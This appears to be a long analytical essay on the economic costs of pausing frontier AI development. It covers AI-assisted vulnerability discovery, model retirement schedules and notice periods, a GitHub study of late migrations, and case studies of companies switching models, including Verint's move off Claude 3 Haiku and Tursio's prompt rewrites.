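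Models released since then have found more flaws. OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security work, to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said several earlier generations of frontier models had already helped harden the browser. A company that had stopped upgrading at the previous generation would presumably have missed many of the 81.

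Attackers could benefit just as much. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The results show how abruptly a new generation can gain a capability, but AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the test does not show that they could evade a capable security team.

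If everyone observed a pause, defenders would not need GPT-6 Cyber's successor to protect them from attackers who had it. They would also have time to deal with the problems current models have already found. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that Patch the Planet, a project of OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits, listed 1,995 findings in 68 open-source projects on October 25, 2026, of which 1,316 still needed a fix. The project had written 679 patches, and the software's maintainers had accepted 466. Patches also need careful testing. Trail of Bits found 21 regressions in more than 130 changes that projects had already merged.

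OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a period when AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. OpenAI, which sells models to defenders, uses this idea to argue for deploying them quickly. But if the window closes when attackers get equally good models, a pause that held would keep it open longer, and the security argument would at least partly reverse. Attackers could still use today's models, but they would have fewer flaws to find as companies fixed them.

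Much of the security work also doesn't require a new model. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the AISI results by advising organisations to take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws within hours and keep tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

Wider access to existing models would also help. Some security researchers complain that OpenAI's limits on its defender programme put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. Defenders who already have access have had encouraging results. *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, also from OpenAI,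 cites a review of 27 software projects by two EU cybersecurity bodies, which used models from OpenAI and others. Software maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues it found and confirmed 95% as genuine. OpenAI could still give more defenders the same tools during a pause that only stopped training.

If some developers evade the pause, attackers could use their models instead of renting one from a company that observes it. Mediafax, citing WIRED, reports a test by the evaluation company Vals in which a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives in two simulated break-ins and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. An attempt cost $2–3 with DeepSeek's model and $17–46 with OpenAI's. The gap in performance was wider on the harder of the two networks, where OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

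Mosk cites an AISI finding that two leading Chinese models perform on cyber tasks like US models released four to seven months earlier. If US developers stopped and Chinese developers continued at the same pace, Chinese models would, on those figures, match the frozen US ones within about seven months and then pass them. Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because the companies that run them watch for abuse. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that defenders should therefore have wide access to the best closed models. He is arguing against limits on release, but the argument applies equally to a pause that stopped only closed models.

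If the Chinese developers published their models' weights, defenders could download them too, although some banks and government agencies might not be allowed to use them. A developer that kept a better model secret would be more dangerous. The security argument depends heavily on enforcement because a single company that evaded the rules and had a much better hacking model could threaten every company that runs vulnerable software, whereas evasion in an ordinary market only takes some customers from competitors. Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, has called for a negotiated freeze with China. NPR quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that any such agreement needs "ironclad verifiability" unless it is so limited that cheating would not be a military disaster.

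### Plans built on future models

Companies can lose money from a pause in model improvement even while their products still work. In an interview transcribed as Versolexis' *Inside Claude Code with its creator Boris Cherny*, Cherny says that Anthropic builds for "the model six months from now" and advises founders to do the same. When Anthropic released Claude Code, it wrote perhaps 10% of his code. He had started work on it months earlier, in September 2024, according to *Build for the model six months from now*, another set of notes on the interview. The project depended on models improving, which they did.

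Some customers also plan for future models. Anthropic's *Q&A* with Ramp, which sells corporate cards and finance software, promotes an interview about why Ramp's engineers "refuse to build for the model that exists today". The Q&A is marketing, and Ramp is probably more adventurous than most businesses.

Suppose a software company wants to sell an agent that prepares tax returns. Current models get 80 out of 100 returns right, and the company thinks customers will pay once models get 95 right. It expects such a model in six months and hires ten engineers at $200,000 a year each to have the product ready. If a pause begins after three months, the company will have spent $500,000 on salaries for a product it can't sell, even though its existing products work as before.

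The company also loses the profits it hoped to make from the agent. But StackBlitz would have suffered the same kind of loss without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counting it again would exaggerate the cost of a pause. The only extra loss from planning ahead is the wasted preparation, minus whatever the company can reuse. The company bears this loss even if the pause applies to everyone, but only once, and notice reduces it. If governments announced the pause six months ahead, the company would not have hired the engineers. A pause that began without warning, or whose length nobody could predict, would waste more preparation.

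A pause would save some companies money because they could use their code for longer instead of replacing it when a new model makes it unnecessary. Cherny says that Claude Code's developers rewrite it constantly and that none of its code existed six months earlier.

### Losses to users, developers and investors

Many of the most prominent objections to a pause concern the companies that make models. Cohere has a large stake in whether it can catch up with OpenAI, but the outcome might make no noticeable difference to a retailer that uses a model to sort its email.

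Suppose a future model would save an insurer $10 million a year, and the developer would charge $4 million a year for it and spend $1 million a year running it. If a pause stops the developer from building it, the insurer loses $6 million a year and the developer loses $3 million a year, less what it saves by not training the model. The developer's share price would also fall, but this mostly reflects the same lost profits, so it isn't an additional loss. The cost to businesses that use AI is the insurer's $6 million a year.

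StackBlitz belongs on both sides of this division. It rents models, so if sales of Bolt fell, a business that uses AI would lose money. It has also raised $135 million from investors, and Forbes valued it at $700 million in August 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. Some of that value presumably reflected a hope that better models would improve Bolt. If that didn't happen, the investors would lose money even if every existing customer stayed.

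The same is true of OpenAI and Anthropic on a much larger scale, since both are considering stock market listings. People disagree about how badly a pause would hurt them. The subtitle of *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the biggest models "may not be the best sales pitch". A developer that stopped training frontier models would also save the cost of training them.

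Investors' losses could still hurt customers. If a developer relies on new investment to cover the cost of running its models, and investors leave because no better models are coming, it may have to raise prices or close some services. The retailer could then lose the model it uses, even though the pause allowed the developer to keep running it.

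## How long old versions last, and what customers do when they are retired

Businesses also lose the models they rent when a financially healthy provider retires an old version to make room for a new one. Records of these retirements show how long a business can stay on one version and how many stay until it is retired, but they are weaker evidence of why those businesses stay that long.

### Service lives of 12 to 29 months

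The table lists six versions, with the time from each one's release until the provider's own API stops accepting requests for it.

| Model version | Release | Retirement | Service life | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 29 months | 92 days |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 183 days |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
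| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | 14 months | 60 days |

The retirement dates and notice periods come from the schedules that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The date in a version's name isn't always the day customers could first use it. For example, the full name of Claude Opus 4.5 ends in 20251101, but Anthropic released the model on November 24.

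The two versions from 2024 in the table last more than two years, and the four from 2025 last 12 to 16 months. This comparison may overstate the decline, because Anthropic retired another 2024 model, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after about a year. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) mentions trackers that put typical lives at 6–12 months, down from 18–24, but all six versions in the table last at least 12 months. Shorter lives are easier to find among specialised models. For example, OpenAI will shut down gpt-image-2, which generates pictures, less than ten months after the April 2026 date in its name.

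Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each active model. For Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on September 22, 2026, that date is September 22, 2027. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on its first anniversary, so a customer can't count on much more than a year. Some models last longer than promised. The guaranteed period for Claude Haiku 4.5 ended on October 15, 2026, but Anthropic still listed it as active after retiring Sonnet 4.5.

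A business that stays on an old version until it is shut down has less time to use the replacement, which has usually been out for months by then. In September 2025, OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut down a 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo on September 28, 2026. It recommended gpt-5-mini or gpt-4.1-mini as the replacement, according to a table quoted in the forum thread *Is GPT 4.1 Mini API getting retired?* A business that used the full year and then moved to gpt-5-mini would have to move again 74 days later, when OpenAI shuts that model down too. If it moved to gpt-4.1-mini instead, it would have 108 days.

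### How much warning customers get

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as coding models. Previews may get as little as two weeks, and OpenAI advises businesses not to use them for critical work unless they can switch models quickly. It reserves the right to retire any model sooner for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model.

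Anthropic now rarely gives customers more than its minimum notice before retiring a model. It gave 181 days' notice for Claude 2 and 189 days' for Claude 3 Opus, but 60 to 62 days' for every retirement it has announced since December 2025.

OpenAI has given less notice than the six-month minimum it promised. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini versions of both would shut down 92 days later. Its schedule includes no reason for the short notice. The promise was already public, since a participant in the forum thread *Serious latency issues while migrating from GPT-4o* had quoted it before GPT-4o had a shutdown date. The same participant suggested GPT-4.1 as the first alternative to try, so anyone who took that advice moved to a model that will shut down on the same day as GPT-4o.

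Google's notice periods are harder to measure because, as Kim explains, the company doesn't publish the dates of its announcements. For a generally available Gemini model, it publishes an "earliest" shutdown date and sets the exact date later. For the Gemini 2.0 family, the earliest date was one year after release. Preview models get at least two weeks' notice. Google can also change an exact date, as it did in early March 2026, when it postponed the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash from March 31 to June 1.

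A model's retirement date also depends on where the customer rents it. Anthropic's dates apply wherever Anthropic operates the service, including Microsoft Foundry and the services it manages on Amazon's and Google's clouds. Amazon (on its Bedrock platform) and Google can set different dates for the Claude models they run themselves, because each decides how long an old version is worth the computing capacity it uses. Microsoft can do the same with the OpenAI models it offers on Azure. Anthropic advises customers who use cloud platforms to check which date applies to them instead of waiting for an email.

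Companies that build a model into their own products can drop it much earlier than its developer does. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave Copilot customers 25 days' notice that they would lose the model on June 1, 2026, more than seven months before OpenAI was to remove it from its API. GitHub has promised to keep GPT-5.3-Codex for a year, and OpenAI will remove that model from its API on April 1, 2027, eight weeks after GitHub's guarantee ends.

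Staff who use the ChatGPT app got even less notice. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two smaller models from the app on February 13, but keep them in the API. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT once, when it released GPT-5, but restored it after some subscribers asked for more time to move their work.

Customers who hope to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity have to ask OpenAI's sales team about the price and which models are eligible, because the company's shutdown schedule lists neither. The capacity might be worth buying for a bank that would otherwise have to repeat months of tests, but probably not for a retailer that uses a model to sort its email.

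### Most open-source projects moved after the shutdown

Kim, of Myongji University in Seoul, used these retirement dates to measure how late customers move. The history of a public GitHub project is a list of commits, which are saved code changes with a date and a short message from the programmer. Kim searched commits from 2024 to September 2026 for the names of retired models together with words such as "deprecated", "migrate" and "shutdown". The search found 22,555 commits in 17,703 projects. Of these commits, 5,139 named a model or service that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had officially deprecated and appeared to move away from it. For 3,933 of them, the shutdown date had already passed, so Kim could compare it with the commit date.

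Of those 3,933 commits, 72% came after the shutdown. The keyword search had also picked up irrelevant changes, so two researchers in Kim's group independently read a sample of 300 commits. They judged only 62% of the sample to be genuine migrations. Many of the others updated a list of available models or mentioned a model's name for an unrelated reason. The two researchers agreed closely on five of the six things they recorded, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.89 and 0.95 for those five (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce).

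False matches were more common before a shutdown than after it, so the raw data understated the share of migrations that were late. If 28 of 100 commits came before the shutdown and 72 after, and 45% of the early commits and 80% of the late ones were genuine migrations, there would be about 13 early migrations and 58 late ones. That would make 82% of the genuine migrations late. Kim's correction, which used separate rates for each provider, also gave 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

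The median migration came 39 days after the shutdown. Only 9% of the late migrations came within a week and 27% within a month. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones. Experience didn't help much either. Among 85 projects that went through two or more retirements, 73% of migrations were late the first time and the same share were late afterwards, although the repeat migrations came sooner after the shutdown.

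In 94% of the migrations, programmers had to edit the source code because they had hard-coded the model's name, meaning they had written it directly into the program. In 26% of the migrations, they had to change the name in three or more files. If programmers keep the name in a settings file, they can change it once for the whole program.

Some developers didn't notice that their model had been retired. In 8% of the genuine migrations, the software had hidden the failure. One chatbot, for example, turned the provider's error message into an apology, and a program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Kim also found developers who learned of a retirement only when their requests began to fail. Providers send notices by email, which doesn't help if the account belongs to a contractor who has left. OpenAI now lets software look up a model's shutdown date, but someone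 still has to write the code to check it.

Few projects left the provider that had retired their model. Of the 2,236 commits that named a new model, 8% switched to a different provider and another 16% added a second provider. Most of the rest moved to a newer model from the same company. Some of the growth in a new model's usage will therefore come from customers who had to replace a retired model, whether or not they wanted the newer one.

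### Whether longer notice helps

Kim concludes that longer notice is the clearest way to reduce late migration. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before shutting down its models, and an estimated 89% of migrations came after the shutdown. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a service for building chatbots and similar tools, and Kim estimates that only 13% of migrations came after the shutdown.

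This comparison sets an average over several retirements against a single one, and the figures for individual retirements vary much more:

| Retirement | Notice | Migrations after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62 days | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 days | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 days | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 days | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 days | 97% |
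| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 days | 71% |
| Assistants API | 365 days | 14% |

(Kim gives the last figure as 13% in the text and 14% in a table.)

Across the 13 retirements for which Kim had enough data, longer notice was associated with fewer late migrations, but the correlation was moderate (−0.53) and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Two retirements with six months' notice had late migration rates of 59% and 97%.

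Kim also ran a regression on individual commits, in which multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cut the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. The result is nominally highly statistically significant, but every commit responding to the same retirement has the same notice period, so the thousands of commits provide only about 13 separate tests of the effect of notice.

The 13% figure for the Assistants API is probably too low as well. OpenAI shut the service down on August 26, 2026, and Kim's data end in September, so late migrations had only about five weeks to appear. On average, only 27% of late migrations came within a month of a shutdown. If users of the Assistants API follow the same pattern, the late share will eventually reach about 36%. Kim acknowledges that the data for recent retirements are incomplete, and points out that leaving the Assistants API means rewriting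 code rather than changing a name, which may have led people to plan ahead. A year's notice probably helps, but by less than the gap between 89% and 13% suggests.

Customers may respond less to a retirement date they expect to change than to a firm one. In the week after Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, the number of migrations was 25 times the earlier weekly average. Google had moved the retirement date for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and migrations from that model continued at 23 to 29 a week from February to July 2026, with no rush before or after the shutdown. Kim could not tell whether this was because Google had switched the model off gradually or because the projects depended on it less.

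### Late migration and broken software

Roughly a third of the migrations Kim studied seem to have fixed something that a retirement had broken. Kim's abstract describes all the late migrations as coming after the application had started failing, but the two researchers who read the sample classed only 40% of the genuine late migrations as repairs to software in production. Another 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and 14% were tidying of model lists. The estimate of a third takes 40% of the 82% of migrations that were late, and it is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of commits for each provider. Some developers may also have moved their live software in time and cleaned up the public code later, which Kim would have counted as late.

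The study also wasn't designed to find businesses that upgrade early. Kim excluded commits made more than 30 days before a retirement was announced. That makes sense for a study of responses to retirements, but it leaves out everyone who had already moved to a better model. Suppose 1,000 projects adopt a model and 800 leave it within a year because they prefer its successor. The provider then announces the retirement, and 164 of the remaining 200 move after the shutdown. Under Kim's method, 82% of migrations would be late, even though only about 16% of the original users had stayed that long.

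Kim's count also misses projects that never moved off the old model, and those whose programmers replaced it without naming it in the commit message. GitHub's search returns a limited number of results, so the data for the busiest months are incomplete.

The largest limitation is the reliance on public code. Some companies publish the code of products they sell, but GitHub also holds many student exercises, demonstrations and abandoned experiments. More than 90% of the late migrations took longer than a week, whereas a company whose customers couldn't place orders would presumably fix the fault within hours. This suggests that much of the software wasn't important to anyone. A project that can do without its model for a month has low service dependence, so we can learn little from its owner's delay about a bank or retailer that relies on its model for essential work.

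### Many projects never chose a fixed version

Customers who switch late may have wanted to keep a version they had tested. This explanation best fits developers who pin a version, and many don't. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic detector over 692 open-source Python projects and found at least one unpinned model name in 381 of them (55%). In their earlier study of 200 projects, the share was 36%.

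The larger sample consists mostly of active projects. The researchers searched GitHub for projects with at least three stars, which users give to bookmark a project, and at least one update in the past year. They then added 100 projects from an earlier study by another group. They report a total of 692 projects, but their target of 500 plus the additional 100, minus eight duplicates, makes 592.

To test the detector, the team compared its results with hand-labelled files. The detector reported 97 unpinned calls, of which 84 were real, and missed another 14. That gives a precision of 87% (the share of its reports that were correct) and a recall of 86% (the share of real cases that it found). The two kinds of error almost cancel out in the total number of calls (97 reported, 98 real), but they may not in the count of projects, because one false report is enough to misclassify a project.

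Most of the errors occur because the detector checks each file separately. If a programmer sets the model's name in one file and calls the model from another, the detector may miss the connection. It might also misclassify undated snapshot names, such as claude-opus-4-6, as aliases.

The 55% also includes projects that pin most of their calls. A project counts even if its main program names a dated version and only a small test script uses an alias, so the share of projects that leave their main model unpinned could be lower. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that businesses generally fix their software to one version, at least if companies write their private code in a similar way.

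Kim's finding that 94% of migrations involved hard-coded names doesn't support that claim, because a programmer can hard-code an alias as easily as a dated version. Kim's two readers agreed that a pinned version had caused the problem in only 6 of 118 genuine migrations. They found this harder to judge than anything else in the sample (kappa was 0.62), and Kim treats the result as a lower bound. Still, together with the hidden failures and unread emails, the result suggests that many late migrations come from developers neglecting old code rather than deciding that an old model is better than a new one.

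### What developers complain about

Developers who complain about a retirement often explain what they need. Posts on OpenAI's forum in 2026 describe several different problems, though the developers who post there aren't a representative sample of businesses, because customers who migrated without trouble have little reason to write.

Short notice is the most obvious one. In April 2026, OpenAI sent developers a list of 29 models that it would shut down, 18 in July and 11 in October, to "improve reliability and simplify model selection". One person who replied in the thread *Deprecation notice* called the list ridiculous and the schedule "super fast", and planned to try Mistral, Chinese or open-source models before fine-tuning another model with OpenAI. Another had put a great deal of work into fine-tuned models and would lose them along with the originals. Fine-tuning customers have a stronger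 complaint than most because they can't transfer their fine-tuning to the successor model. If Kim's figures apply here, though, most customers who threaten to leave will stay.

The list caused confusion. The email had wrongly included a model for searching text, and the list had one model that OpenAI had already switched off. Another entry, the March 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-tts, which turns text into speech, briefly disappeared from OpenAI's website and then returned. Developers in the thread wanted to keep it because its December successor didn't follow instructions properly. One said that the recommended replacement, a model for live conversation, made no sense for the task. Another user had already found a new supplier by the time the entry returned, though OpenAI's current schedule keeps the March version available until January 6, 2027, more than five months after the date in the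 email.

**Missing equivalents.** The developer who started the thread about GPT-4.1 mini had spent about four years working on a system that uses a model as part of its internal logic. The system needs quick answers in a strict format, which GPT-4.1 mini provided reliably. GPT-5 mini, which reasons before it answers, took longer and sometimes added explanations that broke the format, so the system had to repeat the request. The developer had also tried models from Google and Anthropic without success. Others in the thread reported similar problems in their own products.

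At that time OpenAI still recommended GPT-4.1 models as replacements for older ones, and a participant reassured the developer that GPT-4.1 mini wasn't being retired. The developer hoped it never would be, so they could "just keep building". OpenAI has since deprecated GPT-4.1 mini and recommends gpt-6-luna instead.

The developer asked OpenAI either to maintain a range of fast models that don't reason or to provide better controls for turning reasoning off. This request was broader than a wish for stability, because a new model that was quick and followed instructions would have solved the problem as well as the old one did. The developer complained that newer models had become worse at the one task this program needed while improving at tasks it didn't need.

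**Price.** The participant who suggested GPT-4.1 to someone leaving GPT-4o warned that gpt-5.5 would triple the price, or more than triple it once the customer paid for its reasoning. The company in *Clarification needed* that classifies items with gpt-5-mini had a similar worry, and OpenAI has since changed the replacement it recommends from gpt-5.4-mini to gpt-6.1-terra. Price may matter much more than quality to a business like this. If it spends $20,000 a month on a model that already classifies almost everything correctly, a replacement at twice the price costs an extra $240,000 a year for almost no benefit.

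Some developers would rather pay more than switch models. In *Deprecation of chat-gpt-4o-latest*, a developer considers GPT-5.1 less creative and less perceptive than the model it was meant to replace, despite its better scores on some benchmarks. The developer offered to pay more and asked OpenAI to keep the old model until a real equivalent was ready. The name chatgpt-4o-latest had no date and followed the model in the ChatGPT app, so even this wasn't a request for a pinned version. OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, 2026. A halt to new models would have done this developer little harm if OpenAI had kept the old one running, but a developer who had already lost a fast model and found no substitute would still have needed a new one.

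## What it costs to change models, and what staying put reveals

Editing the code is usually the quick part of a migration. For a typical application that only sends prompts to a model, Kim found changes in just two files. But a record of code changes doesn't include the hours a company spends checking that the new model still does the job. If those hours would cost more than a better model is worth, the company will keep its old version, even if it would prefer the better one. So we need to know what a migration costs before treating late migration as a sign that businesses don't need better models.

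### The steps of a migration

For the retailer that sorts its customers' email with GPT-4o, the obvious first candidate is gpt-6-luna, the replacement OpenAI recommends. The retailer might add one or two cheap models from other companies. It would rule out any model it can't use for legal or contractual reasons, such as one whose provider would process the emails in the wrong country.

The retailer then sends each candidate a few hundred old emails with the existing prompt and checks the format of the replies. A model that adds an explanation to its one-word answer fails this check, even if the answer is correct. The retailer may also need to change the request. In its checklist for customers moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, Anthropic warned that they could set only one of two controls on the randomness of the output, so anyone whose code set both had to edit it.

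The retailer measures correctness by comparing each reply with the team that handled the email. A company that has no examples with known answers now has to collect them. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), of the consultancy Thoughtworks, advise companies in *AI Assurance* to maintain such test sets as carefully as their program code and to run them at every model change. They warn that a model can lead the public benchmarks and still break a company's formatting rules.

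If the results are worse than before, the retailer rewrites the prompt. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes OpenAI's advice to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family and "not a drop-in replacement" for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* explains that older prompts often spell out each step because earlier models needed this, and that these instructions can make the newer model's answers worse. Developers should instead start from the smallest prompt that does the job, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*. This can be a lot of work, because a prompt that has grown over two years may contain a line for every mistake the old model used to make, and someone has to find out which lines still matter.

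The retailer also compares speed and price. It has to measure the price on its own emails, because a model that writes longer answers costs more even at the same rate per word.

The last step is a gradual release. GitLab, which makes programming tools, has a guide for its own engineers called *Model Migration Process*. It describes using a feature flag, a switch that controls which customers get the new model. Engineers turn it on for a small share of customers, watch for problems and then raise the share. If something goes wrong, they turn the flag off and everyone returns to the old model. This works only while the old model is still running, which is presumably one reason GitLab aims to finish at least two to four weeks before a provider's cut-off date.

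GitLab allows one to two weeks for a simple move between models from the same provider, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7. It allows one to two months for a move to a new provider or a major version change. These are times from start to finish, and several teams share the work.

### Verint's move from Claude 3 Haiku

Verint, a US company that sells software to call centres, went through most of these steps when it had to choose a new model for one of its main services. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The service mainly helps call-centre staff answer questions while they deal with customers. It handles an average of 5.3 million chats a month for dozens of companies, across six regions of the world. For each question, it finds relevant documents, and the model writes an answer from them or reports that it can't.

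The service ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Verint considered its quality sufficient for current business use. Verint switched models because Claude 3 Haiku was approaching retirement, and it wanted a replacement that was no worse. The company sells more than a dozen products that use language models and says it has faced a migration like this roughly every 12 months.

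Verint's internal review first removed many models because of bias, privacy, licensing, cost or regional availability. Eleven candidates remained, from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models failed the format check because they didn't reliably produce the structured text that the service's software reads. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same problem until Verint added examples to the prompt.

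To measure correctness, Verint used 200 questions from each of two public test sets, HotpotQA and SQuAD, and 51 of its own about customer-service documents. (The percentages Casey and colleagues report for Verint's own questions fit a total of 94 better than 51.) The questions produced thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so Verint had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judge them against the source documents.

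The judge also makes mistakes, so three people first marked a sample of answers by hand. On Verint's own questions, the judge accepted 37 of the 40 correct answers, but also 5 of the 14 wrong ones. Verint therefore gave each accepted answer only partial credit. With these error rates, an accepted answer counts as about 0.71 of a correct one and a rejected answer as about 0.13. If the judge accepts 80 of 100 answers from a new model and 65 of 100 from the old one, their scores are about 59 and 51, so the new model's lead shrinks from 15 points to about nine.

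The judge's error rates are uncertain because the hand-marked sample was small. Verint therefore repeated the calculation many times with different plausible rates, which gave a range for each model's lead. If the whole range was above zero, Verint could be fairly confident that the new model was better. The method starts by assuming that any answer is as likely to be right as wrong. This pulls all the models' scores towards the middle, so the real differences are probably larger than the estimates. Verint dropped SQuAD because the hand-marked sample had too few wrong answers to measure the judge's errors on it.

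Verint dropped Amazon's Nova Micro because it did worse than Claude 3 Haiku, and dropped Nova Lite and Google's Gemma 3 because it couldn't show that either did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate but too slow. The table compares Claude 3 Haiku with the five remaining models. The correctness columns give each model's estimated lead over Claude 3 Haiku in percentage points, and the response times are medians on Verint's own questions.

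| Model | Correctness, Verint's questions | Correctness, HotpotQA | Response time | Price | Regions covered outside the US (of 4) | Processes files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku (old) | – | – | 1.06 s | Middle | 4 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.8 | +8.2 | 1.10 s | High | 1 | Yes |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 | +6.4 | 0.62 s | Low | 4 | No |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 | +5.6 | 1.11 s | Middle | 1 | No |
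| Nova Pro | +5.6 | +6.8 | 0.47 s | High | 2 | Yes |
| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 | +4.8 | 0.59 s | Middle | 1 | Yes |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest estimated correctness on both sets, but it was expensive and covered only one of the four regions. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main model and Nova 2 Lite for work involving files. It also rewrote the prompt for Nova 2 Lite in several ways, by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the prompt it had written for Claude 3 Haiku.

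Verint was content with its old model, yet by its own estimates the replacement was more accurate, faster and cheaper. With Qwen3-32B, the share of Verint's test questions that the service declined to answer fell from 11.7% to 3.2%. "Sufficient" had only meant that the service was good enough to sell, so an outsider who saw a large business running happily on a two-year-old model might have wrongly concluded that it had nothing to gain from newer ones.

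Verint's choice of Qwen3-32B also suggests that it places limited value on extra accuracy, since it gave up about three points on its own questions for a lower price and wider coverage. Verint still benefited from progress in AI, but mostly by getting a small model that does the work for less money. These results come from tests in English before the release, so they don't show whether customers noticed a difference. Casey and colleagues also don't say what the migration cost.

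### Tursio's prompts stopped working

Verint's old prompt transferred well to a new model. The start-up Tursio had more trouble, according to *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025). Tursio sells a tool that lets employees question a company's databases in plain English. One question triggers 33 calls to language models on average, so if an extra 0.1% of calls failed, about 3% of questions would be affected.

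Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. OpenAI announced the model's retirement in June 2024, with a year's notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025, OpenAI deprecated that model too, with three months' notice, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1. With Tursio's original prompts, GPT-4-32k passed 100% of the company's tests, GPT-4.5-preview 97.3% and GPT-4.1 98%.

Some failures were subtle. The newer models treated a column named TIMES_LATE, which presumably counts late payments, as if it were about dates. GPT-4.1 left out the sorting step when a question mentioned "last three months". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added messages that Tursio's software couldn't read. OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model follows instructions more literally and guesses less at what the user meant. Tursio's engineers therefore rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and more examples,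 and some grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

The first migration took a couple of months. Tursio then built 110 test questions, drawn from its customers' real use and sorted into three levels of difficulty. Its engineers now run these questions on a new model, fix the prompts that fail, and repeat until everything passes. Tripathi and colleagues say this shortens a migration to a couple of weeks. Tursio therefore won't have to repeat some of the work it did for the first migration.

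Tursio had refined its prompts until GPT-4-32k passed, which put the later models at a disadvantage, so the old model's perfect score doesn't show that it was the best of the three. Scores were also capped at 100%, so the tests couldn't show whether GPT-4.1 gave customers anything new. We know only that Tursio spent weeks or months regaining its earlier results. If Tursio still uses GPT-4.1, it will have to switch models again by January 14, 2027.

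### Regressions that average scores hide

A company can also break its product by moving to a model with a better average score. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions from three public tests, 50 times each, with the same prompts and settings. They counted a question as improved or regressed if its share of correct answers rose or fell by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

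| Move | Test | Change in average score | Questions improved | Questions regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Hard maths | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Hard maths | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
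| | Hard maths | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | Following instructions | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every model change raised scores on some questions and lowered them on others. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but scores fell on one question in twelve. A company that looked only at the average would have approved the change without seeing those declines.

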